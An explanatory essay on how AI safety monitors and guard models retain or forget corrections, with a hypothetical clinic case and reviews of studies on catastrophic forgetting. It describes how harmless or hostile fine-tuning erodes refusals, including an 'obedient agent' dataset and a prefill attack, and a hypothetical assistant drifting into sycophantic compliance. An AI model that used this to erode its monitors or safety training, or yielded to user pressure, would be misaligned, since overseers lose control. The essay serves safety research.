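# How alignment monitors should retain or forget corrections over long deployments

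## What a monitor's corrections are and how updates can lose them

An alignment monitor is a classifier, or a language model used as one, that flags or blocks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions when they break a set of rules. Companies use monitors to stop dangerous requests to chatbots and unauthorised actions by AI agents, which are systems that act for a user by doing things such as sending email or running code. The people who run a monitor correct its mistakes. Each correction pairs a case the monitor misclassified with the right label, and changes how the monitor decides later cases. Corrections accumulate over months or years. Some express constraints that should hold for as long as the system runs, while others were right when they were made but are now wrong.

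*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety strategy, describes a monitor as a cheap AI judge that stands in for human oversight where checking every action by hand would cost too much. When the judge raises a flag, the operator can shut the system down, send the incident to an audit, or replace the suspicious action with a safer one. False alarms matter because shutdowns and audits are expensive, but misses matter at least as much because the monitor may be the last line of defence. Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

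Corrections come from users who complain that the monitor blocked something harmless or let something bad through, from reviewers who audit flagged cases and overturn some of them, and occasionally from incidents, such as leaks, that expose misses nobody had reported. Their quality varies widely. In *LiSA* (2026), a proposal for guardrails that keep adapting after release, the corrections are user reports that arrive irregularly and may be noisy. Some reports may also be hostile. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that learning from deployment logs can carry attackers' prompts and malicious web content into the training data.

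Developers traditionally apply a correction by retraining the monitor. They add the case to a training set and adjust the monitor's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The correction is then stored in the same weights as everything else the monitor has learned, so nobody can later find it and delete it.

Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra parameters. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does roughly this, using small probes that read a frozen safety classifier's internal state and estimate whether its verdict is correct under the deployer's own policy. It reserves fine-tuning for episodes that the probes cannot fix. The tests covered English single-turn moderation with simulated drift. Alternatively, the operator can store the correction as a memory entry, which the monitor looks up when a similar case arrives. If the monitor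 is a language model that reads its rules from a written policy, someone can edit the policy.

People can read corrections stored as text, which is an advantage. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that when agents learn by keeping notes, an overseer can inspect what they have learned and step in. But corrections stored as text can still be lost. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* includes updates to prompts, memories, tools and policies among the changes that can accidentally remove safety behaviour that used to work.

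### Two corrections in one deployment

In a hypothetical example, a group of clinics runs an AI agent that handles scheduling, billing and correspondence. A monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, about 10,000 actions per working day. In January the monitor lets the agent email a spreadsheet of patients' diagnoses to an outside billing consultant. The privacy officer labels the case "block", because health records must not leave the organisation.

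In February the security team finds a flaw in a file converter that the agent uses. An attacker can use a doctored document to run commands on the clinics' servers. No patch exists, so the team labels every call to the converter "block". Three months later the vendor patches the flaw and the clinics install the new version. From then on, the right label for an ordinary converter call is "allow".

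The privacy correction is a durable constraint. The converter correction has become an outdated fix.

Suppose an update in June erases the privacy correction. If the agent attempts such a transfer twice a month, the monitor now misses two leaks among some 220,000 actions. Its overall accuracy drops by about a thousandth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice on a dashboard. The clinics will probably learn of the leaks from a patient or a regulator.

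Now suppose the monitor retains both the privacy correction and the converter block. At 200 converter calls a day, it blocks 4,400 harmless actions a month, or 2% of everything the agent does. Staff may switch to an unvetted converter or start approving flags without reading them. Because privacy flags arrive in the same queue, repeated false alarms about the converter can lead staff to approve the leak that the January correction was meant to prevent.

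Researchers have measured the harm from keeping outdated material, though in agents' own memories rather than in monitors. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared agents reusing stored skills before and after their environment changed, across four task settings and two models. Skills that had once helped could cut task performance by more than 10 percentage points relative to having no skill, or raise execution cost by nearly 40%. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which the facts reversed. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that gave priority to the most recent entry also scored 0.21.

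Soatto's remedy replays checks from earlier successful runs, sees whether the results conflict with the stored skill, and repairs only the part that conflicts. Nobody has to tell the system what changed, and accuracy rose by up to 67 points over reusing the stale skill. It's not obvious how to apply this to the converter, because blocked calls never run and the monitor's logs will therefore never contain a safe run. Someone has to test the patched converter separately or tell the monitor about the patch.

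Dropping an outdated correction has risks too. In *The Memory Trap*, Lampinen (2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions, using six frontier models. Notes from legitimate repairs of outdated software tests led agents to weaken correct tests on later tasks, including tests that catch broken safeguards. A memory entry like "old security blocks no longer apply" could cause the same mistake at the clinics if only the converter block had lapsed.

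### Input drift and label change

Input drift is a change in which inputs $x$ the monitor receives, without any change in the right label $y$ for a given input. In probability notation, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Label change is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so the same input should now get a different label.

Suppose the clinics start sending documents through a chat app, and the agent begins attaching photographs of patient charts instead of spreadsheets. This is input drift. The monitor learned from spreadsheets, so it may well do badly on photographs and will need new examples. But the right label for all of those examples is still "block", and the January correction is still true. Input drift can leave a correction unused for months, or too narrow to catch the new cases. It can't make the correction false, because a correction states the right label for a kind of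 input, and input drift doesn't change that label. Only a label change can make a correction false, as the patch did to the converter block.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) gives three reasons why models in critical settings need regular updates: shifting inputs, newly discovered vulnerabilities and evolving regulation. The first is input drift. A new vulnerability usually changes labels, and repairing it changes them back. New regulation can flip the labels on a large class of cases overnight.

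The line between the two depends partly on what the monitor can see. If each logged action included the converter's version number, "block version 4.1" would always be correct, and calls to version 4.2 would be a new kind of input with its own label. So a correction is less likely to become outdated if it specifies when it applies. But this doesn't always work. In February nobody knew which version would include the patch, and when an organisation revises its policy, the action itself looks the same.

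### Why updates overwrite earlier corrections

Training works out, for each weight, which small change would reduce the error on the current examples, and then makes that change. If the current examples are all fake invoices, nothing in the calculation protects a weight that also helps the monitor recognise health records. The result can be catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a model trains on new data. Researchers first saw it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as no less inevitable in modern language models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) names it as the reason why current language models stay largely static after release, and warns that a model which did keep learning could accidentally unlearn its safety training. (Chat models can lose safety training even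 when the new data is harmless.)

Making a monitor's old behaviour harder to change reduces forgetting, but the monitor then also learns less from new corrections. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability, which is keeping earlier behaviour, and plasticity, which is the ability to learn something new. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) named the failure of plasticity "intransigence" and measured it as the difference in accuracy on the newest task between a reference model trained on all the data at once and the model that learned the tasks in sequence.

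Methods for managing the trade-off fall into three families. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares their drawbacks qualitatively. The paper surveys continual learning (training that continues as new data arrives) in language models.

Rehearsal mixes old examples, stored or regenerated, into each new round of training. Chen and colleagues call it the most direct protection against forgetting, but say it needs a lot of storage and has unresolved privacy problems. The clinics would have to keep real patient data in a training buffer to teach the monitor not to release patient data. Rehearsal also reinforces whatever is in the buffer, so converter calls labelled "block" in February will keep training the monitor to block the converter until someone removes or relabels them.

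Regularization adds a training penalty for changing what earlier behaviour depends on. In elastic weight consolidation, which Chaudhry and colleagues extend, each weight has an importance score, and the penalty for moving the weight grows with that score and with the square of the distance moved. This method needs little storage and no old examples. But a weight that scored high because it supported the converter block stays protected after the patch.

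Parameter isolation stores new learning in separate parameters and freezes the old ones. According to Chen and colleagues, this can in principle reduce forgetting to nearly zero, but it slightly delays each decision and lets tasks share less knowledge. The operator can remove the converter block if it has its own module, but the original problem returns on a smaller scale if the block shares a module with twenty other fixes.

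### The forgetting measure and the two test sets

The standard measure of forgetting also comes from Chaudhry and colleagues. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $k$. Forgetting on task $j$ is the best accuracy the model ever had on it before the latest round, minus its accuracy now:

$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}$$

The model's forgetting score is the average of this difference over all the earlier tasks, and lower is better. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 during training, so forgetting on that task is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure compared current accuracy with accuracy just after the task was learned, which gives 0.2 and leaves out the improvement to 0.8. Researchers still use the 2018 version. *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025)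 uses average forgetting as one of two "widely used" metrics. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) divides instead of subtracting, so that a score of 1 means total loss.

For a monitor, a task can be the group of cases that one correction covers. The clinic example now includes a third correction, from April, which blocks payments on fake invoices. The table shows invented results for three monitors after the May update, which should have released the converter.

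| | Best earlier accuracy | Released the converter, kept the rest | Kept every correction | Lost the privacy rule, kept the converter block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records sent outside, "block" | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Converter calls, old label "block" | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fake invoices, "block" | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average forgetting, all three groups | | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
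| Average forgetting, health records and invoices only | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy on converter calls, new label "allow" | | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

By the standard measure, the monitor that did exactly what the clinics wanted scores worst of the three, at 0.32. Nearly all of that score comes from the intended removal of the converter block, which contributes a term of 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95. The monitor that leaks most of the health records scores better, at 0.21. Dividing instead of subtracting doesn't fix the problem, because the released converter block would count as 97% forgotten.

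That assumption was reasonable for Chaudhry and colleagues, who were studying image classifiers on benchmarks such as handwritten digits, where the correct label for an image doesn't change. But it affects the training goal as well as the measure. In Chen and colleagues' formal definition, tasks differ in the distribution of their inputs, and the goal is to minimise the sum of the losses over every task so far, including losses on old labels. Suppose the pooled data holds 900 converter calls labelled "block" and 100 identical ones labelled "allow". Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the monitor does best by giving "block" a probability of 0.9. A model that met the stated goal perfectly would therefore keep blocking a safe tool until the new examples outnumbered the old.

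The intransigence measure fails in a similar way because its reference model trains on the same contradictory pool. The reference would also do badly on the released converter, so a monitor that did not update could look flexible by comparison. Chen and colleagues recognise that preferences drift, and they write that methods for continual alignment must reweight competing memories rather than treat all past knowledge as equally reusable, but their general definition does not account for this reweighting.

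A monitor therefore needs two test sets. The first contains cases whose labels must stay the same, and it measures forgetting. For a rule like the privacy one, the forgetting score should be the false negative rate for each group, because an average over many corrections can hide the loss of a rare one. The second contains cases whose labels must now flip, and it measures accuracy on the new labels. In the last two rows of the table, only the monitor that released the converter does well on both sets.

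The must-stay set should include cases similar to those whose correct verdict has just changed. A converter call that would send patient charts to an outside address must still be blocked in June, but a monitor that has learned "the converter is fine now" may let it through. Lampinen found this kind of overgeneralisation in agents' notes, and a must-stay set containing only emailed spreadsheets would not catch it. Somebody also has to move cases from one set to the other when the rules change, because whether the converter is safe depends on the converter itself and no formula can determine it.

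### Google DeepMind's 2025 statement and what followed

Shah and colleagues describe a possible virtuous cycle in which real-time monitoring turns up candidate failures, developers explore them in depth, and the findings improve the judges and protocol used in training. Continual learning might make this cycle work, but they list several obstacles. Models become less able to learn as training goes on, they forget catastrophically, and the current distribution is hard to estimate from data that keeps changing. A deployed system can also change its own inputs. Their example is language models that claim to be a different model, probably because the Internet contains so many of that model's transcripts.

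They concede that some of these problems may shrink as models grow and that there has been progress on smaller systems, but they still call continual learning for large agent systems "a mostly open problem". They suggest it may be good enough to redo post-training (the stage that shapes a finished base model's behaviour) from the base checkpoint, or to fine-tune the final model on new data. They would still value ways to patch specific failures at very short notice and to predict quickly what else the patch might break.

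For the clinics, redoing post-training on a curated set of corrections would, in principle, handle the privacy rule and the converter together, because someone can remove the February cases from the set before training starts. But this is slow, and in February the security team needed a block the same day, so the converter block went in as a patch at short notice. Shah and colleagues say we lack a way to predict the side effects of such a patch.

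The DeepMind team's latest overview, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), does not revise this assessment or mention continual learning. It still points to the 2025 paper as the best account of the team's overall vision. It reports that monitors now run inside agents deployed within Google, and that the team is improving the monitors' quality, coverage and efficiency.

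Outside the team, opinions differ on how hard the problem is. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) argues that the field has worked on the wrong problems and that important ones remain. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has just co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so some skepticism seems fair. Even if he is right, a cure for forgetting would preserve the privacy rule but wouldn't retire the converter block.

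Researchers also disagree about whether deployed systems should keep learning. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual and that a fixed, thoroughly tested system is not the safer choice. As the world changes, a fixed system either degrades or needs people to step in, while a system that keeps learning might adapt to new safety rules without a full retraining. However, many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model, as the conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out. If a monitor takes in corrections every week, test results from before the last update describe a previous version of the classifier.

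## Chat models that lose safety training when fine-tuned on harmless data

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them. Customers often fine-tune these models again on data unrelated to safety, which can weaken the refusals. Many monitors are also fine-tuned language models and could fail in the same way. In all the experiments below, the models should have kept their refusals, so the results don't show how a monitor should forget outdated corrections, only how it might lose ones that still apply.

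### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They used each dataset separately, for one epoch (a single pass through the data). They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

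After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly raised the rates somewhat less, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. Safety consistently declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so an overall average would have understated the decline in those four. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the decline worse.

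Qi and colleagues also tried rehearsal, mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. This helped, but even the best result was more than three times the rate before fine-tuning.

They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against harmlessness. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists more specific causes that researchers have since proposed. Safety training may affect only the start of an answer, or only a small share of the weights. Models may revert toward what they learned in pretraining, the much longer first stage of training on general text. Or the fine-tuning data may resemble the safety data too closely.

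### When the new data resemble the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested the last of these in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. Companies don't publish their safety data, so the team did its own safety training on Llama-2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained one version on the safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data, another on the least similar, and a third on a random selection. They measured similarity as the cosine between the internal representations of the two sets of examples in a model without safety training.

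The 13-billion-parameter model showed the largest gap on harmless data. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, it gave unsafe answers 80.33% of the time if its 5,000 safety examples were the ones most similar to SAMSum, and 70.00% if they were the least similar. Some of that gap probably existed before fine-tuning, when the high-similarity versions averaged 16.67% and the low-similarity versions 10.33%. After the smaller model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its rates were 44.67% with the most similar safety examples and 39.67% with the least similar.

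A few comparisons showed the opposite effect, and the amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. With all roughly 7,700 safety examples, the smaller model's rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.33%, well below the rate with either selection of 5,000. Similarity therefore looks like a real but modest risk factor.

### Safety training that affects only the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer (a token is a word or piece of a word). A version of Llama-2-7B with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions, but the rate fell to 2.1% when they forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Even without safety training, the model could usually continue a refusal once it was started.

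When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. If safety depends this much on how an answer opens, a little fine-tuning on data where answers open helpfully could plausibly undo the safety training.

To test this, they fine-tuned with a penalty concentrated on the first tokens. At position $t$ in a training answer, the loss was

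$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original safety-trained model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training starts off like ordinary fine-tuning. As the model comes to give a training token more probability than the original did, the push to go further fades, and it fades sooner where $\beta_t$ is large. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. This is regularization, but of the outputs rather than the weights.

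Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty that protects the first tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model's summaries were nearly as good. But the rate for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT barely changed on the same data, rising from 1.8% to 2.0% without the penalty and 2.4% with it. The case for protecting the first tokens against harmless fine-tuning therefore rests mainly on Llama-2.

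Developers can also extend safety training beyond the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on examples that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which cut the success of the five-token attack from 42.1% to 2.8% and reduced the later damage from harmless fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text across a whole response about three times as strongly as a standard method. This helps against forced openings but doesn't show that the safety training would survive further fine-tuning.

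### Erased, or present but no longer triggered?

If safety training mainly affects the opening words of a response, a model that stops refusing may still recognise harmful requests. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this kind of loss spurious forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples, devised for the 2023 experiments, that teach a model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent. The examples contain nothing overtly harmful, but their purpose is hostile. The model's safety score fell from 100% to 0%, then recovered to about 99% after training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals.

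A more careful version of the experiment used invented biographies. A model learned to answer questions about one group of people and was then trained on a second group. Within 150 steps of that second training, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the questions about the first group and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved during those 150 steps, and to 96% for copies saved at the end of training. The retraining didn't include the answers being tested, so the model must have kept them.

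Two other papers support this view for safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can disrupt the pathway from a model's internal safety representations to its output, and that a few safety examples restore the refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses. The model's internal state at those markers clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew clearer as the response went on.

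On the other side, *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that even training on school mathematics problems interferes with the internal structure that produces refusals, and reports much better safety when training preserves that structure. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 across five models to 0.03–0.07, and rotated the models' representations of harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees. This is a much larger change than one confined to the first few tokens, but a rotated representation could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even if later layers no longer use it correctly.

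The ten-refusal result is also weaker than it looks. A model learns what people consider harmful from its general training text, so ten refusals might be enough to teach refusal from scratch to a model that had lost all its safety training. Giving the same ten examples to a base model without safety training would test this. The biography experiment avoids this problem, but it concerns facts rather than refusals.

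I think the best account of the disagreement is that fine-tuning both hides old learning and erases it, at different speeds. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies and then on new people whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw that set again, and then slowly declined for good. In their explanation, the internal representations of all the facts share a common component, so early training on the new people pushes them all in the same direction, toward the new answers. This hides the old facts but preserves their positions relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shared shift interferes, and training reverses it. But changes to individual facts keep accumulating, and those are permanent.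 When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall declined slowly without the sudden collapse.

The right repair depends on whether the safety knowledge is hidden or gone. If it is hidden, a short round of training on a few old cases should be enough, and even that may not be necessary. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's "refusal direction", a pattern in its internal activity, back into the fine-tuned weights. If the knowledge is gone, the developer needs to train the model on a broad set of safety data, or return to an earlier copy and redo the later training more carefully.

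The half-and-half test can help a developer choose a repair if there are enough old cases to split. Accuracy right after an update doesn't help, because it looks the same whichever repair is needed. Ten safety examples won't always be enough to repair a model. When Qi and colleagues mixed that many into the obedient-agent training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate fell from 87.3% to 13.0%.

### Training a model to survive later fine-tuning

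All of these repairs depend on whoever does the later training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead change the original safety training so that its effects survive later ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, FRPO, modifies GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above their average.

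GRPO maximises the average reward of the current model $\pi$. FRPO maximises the reward of the worst model $Q$ that later fine-tuning might produce:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\le\rho$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the KL divergence measures how far $Q$'s answers have moved from $\pi$'s, averaged over prompts. (There is also the usual penalty for straying from the starting model.) Nobody has to search for the worst $Q$, because the problem reduces to maximising

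$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. A small $\lambda$ puts more weight on the worst answers, and as $\lambda$ grows the method turns into GRPO.

Suppose one model gets a reward of 0.85 on every answer, while another gets 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9, so it scores higher under GRPO. Under FRPO with $\lambda=0.2$, the first scores 0.85 and the second about 0.45. Fine-tuning could easily make the second model's bad answers more common.

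The team trained Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both methods, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on Alpaca and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On both datasets, the FRPO versions of both models still refused more harmful requests than the GRPO versions. On GSM8K the gap was larger for Mistral, which generally lost safety faster. After the mathematics training, Mistral scored 56.2 on GSM8K with FRPO and 55.5 with GRPO, so the safety gap wasn't simply due to the FRPO model learning less.

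The same approach protected mathematical skill. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics and then on programming. Its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 73.0% to 42.3% with GRPO, but only to 64.5% with the best FRPO setting. The two versions were equally good at programming.

FRPO slows the loss of safety training but doesn't stop it. When the team used reinforcement learning to make the models more helpful, all of them became less safe, and the settings that best preserved safety produced slightly less helpful models. The method also relies on later training staying within a limited distance of the original model.

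### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers now usually do safety training near the end, then freeze the weights and test the model. No later training can overwrite the safety training unless someone fine-tunes the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on AI agents that keep learning, calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that learning during deployment would remove it. Most of an agent's later training data would come from its job, and nobody would have chosen that data with safety in mind.

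The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users push back when it refuses, many for legitimate reasons, and the assistant gradually learns that giving in makes people happy. It passed refusal tests before release, but those results no longer reflect how it behaves, even though no one has attacked it.

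Developers could repeatedly redo safety training so that it again comes last. The post suggests a small amount of character training, which teaches the model the values the developer wants it to have, before each day's redeployment. The quick recoveries that Zheng and colleagues found make this plausible for hidden knowledge, but it might not be enough to offset gradual loss. Developers could also make updates reversible and skip any update based on an output that a monitor rejected. The post also favours updates that people can read and that limit how far the agent can move from the version the developer tested. Learning in deployment could also help with safety by letting developers correct new failures quickly.

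The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on drift, logs of what the model has learned, and a separation between stable safety components and the parts that learn. It also hopes that researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal have survived each update, since these might decay before behaviour does. The evidence on spurious forgetting indicates that refusals can fail while the internal recognition of harm stays intact. A check for that recognition alone would pass a model that had stopped refusing, so the check would also have to cover the connection between recognition and output.

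The post recommends keeping a trusted monitor's weights fixed and stopping the agent from learning how the monitor scores it. That protects the safety training, but corrections would then have to be stored outside the weights.

### What carries over to monitors

Guard models have also collapsed after harmless fine-tuning, so the problem applies to monitors too. The similarity finding may be even more worrying for monitors, because their old and new corrections are usually the same kind of record and often differ in only one detail.

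The explanation based on the first few tokens applies less well to guard models. A guard model often gives its verdict in the first token or two, so there is no long answer in which safety could be missing. A strong penalty on changing those tokens, like other regularization, would preserve the clinics' converter block along with the privacy rule.

The work on hidden facts suggests that one-sided updates are risky. If every correction in June's batch has the verdict "allow", training might push all of the monitor's verdicts toward "allow", including those on health records. This extrapolates from experiments on factual recall, but including some current "block" cases in each batch would be an easy precaution.

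Repair may be harder for a monitor than for a chat model. Ten refusals can be enough to repair a chat model because its general training text already covers what most people consider harmful, but that text doesn't contain one organisation's rule about its billing consultant. Restoring an earlier copy of the monitor isn't safe either, because the copy that still had the privacy rule also had the converter block. The clinics would again need a curated set of corrections without the February cases. FRPO would need the same set, because it protects whatever the training rewards.

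## Guard models that stop working after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) took three guard models trained to detect harmful requests and fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. The models were IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, and WildGuard, an open classifier built on Mistral-7B. Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and none afterward.

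The team fine-tuned each model on 2,000 random Alpaca examples for three passes, or about 188 updates of 32 examples each. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. Alpaca stood in for the harmless data a company might use to adapt an agent and its guard to a field such as law or medicine.

Before and after, the team gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched the answers for keywords. An answer counted as a refusal if it explicitly declined, as compliance if it supplied harmful content, and otherwise as ambiguous. The team also fed in 80 probe prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each. If $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ are the average states for the two groups, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_b$ measure how widely each group spreads around its own average, the separation score is

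$$\frac{\lVert\mu_h-\mu_b\rVert}{\sigma_h+\sigma_b}$$

A third measure, CKA, compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. A value of 1 means the two arrangements are the same, and rotating or resizing a whole arrangement doesn't change the value.

| Before → after fine-tuning | Granite Guardian | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
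| Ambiguous answers | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| Distance between group averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| Separation score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| CKA with the original model | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues explain the collapse of Granite Guardian with a "specialization hypothesis". Because a guard model is trained for one task, it may encode the difference between harmful and harmless in a few internal directions. Training that disturbs those directions would then destroy the model's ability to tell the two apart. As evidence, they report that 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's internal states fell within 32 directions they had identified as relevant to safety, compared with 65% for WildGuard and 51% for Llama Guard.

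The zeros suggest a simpler explanation. If the two group averages coincide to two decimal places, the model was probably producing nearly the same internal state for every prompt, whether it asked for a keylogger or a fact. A numerical failure during training or measurement could also produce these figures. The 77% doesn't rule this out, because if the new states were all zero, it would be the share of the original states that lay in those 32 directions. The paper gives no scores on the Alpaca task, which would show whether the fine-tuned model still worked at all. A guard that outputs nonsense is useless, but an operator would notice it much sooner than a guard that had quietly lost one rule.

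The results for the other two models don't support the paper's claim that internal separation predicts safety behaviour. Both models ended with the same CKA, yet refusals rose in one and fell in the other. WildGuard's group averages moved closer together, but each group also became tighter, so the separation score rose slightly even though refusals fell.

### What the refusal counts measure

Keyword matching is a poor test for models built to output labels. Llama Guard normally answers "safe" or "unsafe" with a category code, so even a correct verdict contains no refusal phrase to match. That is probably why 90% of its answers were ambiguous before fine-tuning. Its refusals may have risen afterwards because fine-tuning on Alpaca trains a model to answer in sentences, some of which are refusals. The test also used only 20 prompts, so each answer changes the refusal rate by five percentage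 points. WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one, and Llama Guard's rose from one to three.

A larger test on WildGuard used four standard collections of harmful prompts (about 390 prompts in total, inferred from the percentages), with Llama Guard as the judge. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, with increases on all four collections. This is better evidence that something deteriorated, but the rate appears to count harmful text that WildGuard wrote rather than harmful requests that it failed to flag. The study doesn't report the false negative rate or the false positive rate on harmless inputs, both of which an operator would want.

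Alpaca also differs from the corrections a real monitor would receive, because fine-tuning on it trains a classifier to chat. The clinics would fine-tune on logged actions labelled "block" or "allow", in the format their monitor already uses. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so an operator who noticed the damage could restore the original guard model by removing the added matrices.

### Guard models fine-tuned on safety cases

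Other researchers have fine-tuned guard models on labelled safety data, which resembles corrections more closely, and have not reported a collapse. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced the original model, describes training it further on ToxicChat, a dataset with different rules. The model needed 20% of the data to do about as well as a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it. Earlier safety training evidently helps a guard learn new rules, but this comparison doesn't measure whether it keeps the old ones.

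*BabelSafe* (2026) tested a guard model after a second stage of training added new rules to its policy. On direct queries, the guard had an F1 score of 0.97 for both the old rules and the new ones. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct.) However, this guard reads the rules along with each input, so it depends less on what its weights retain.

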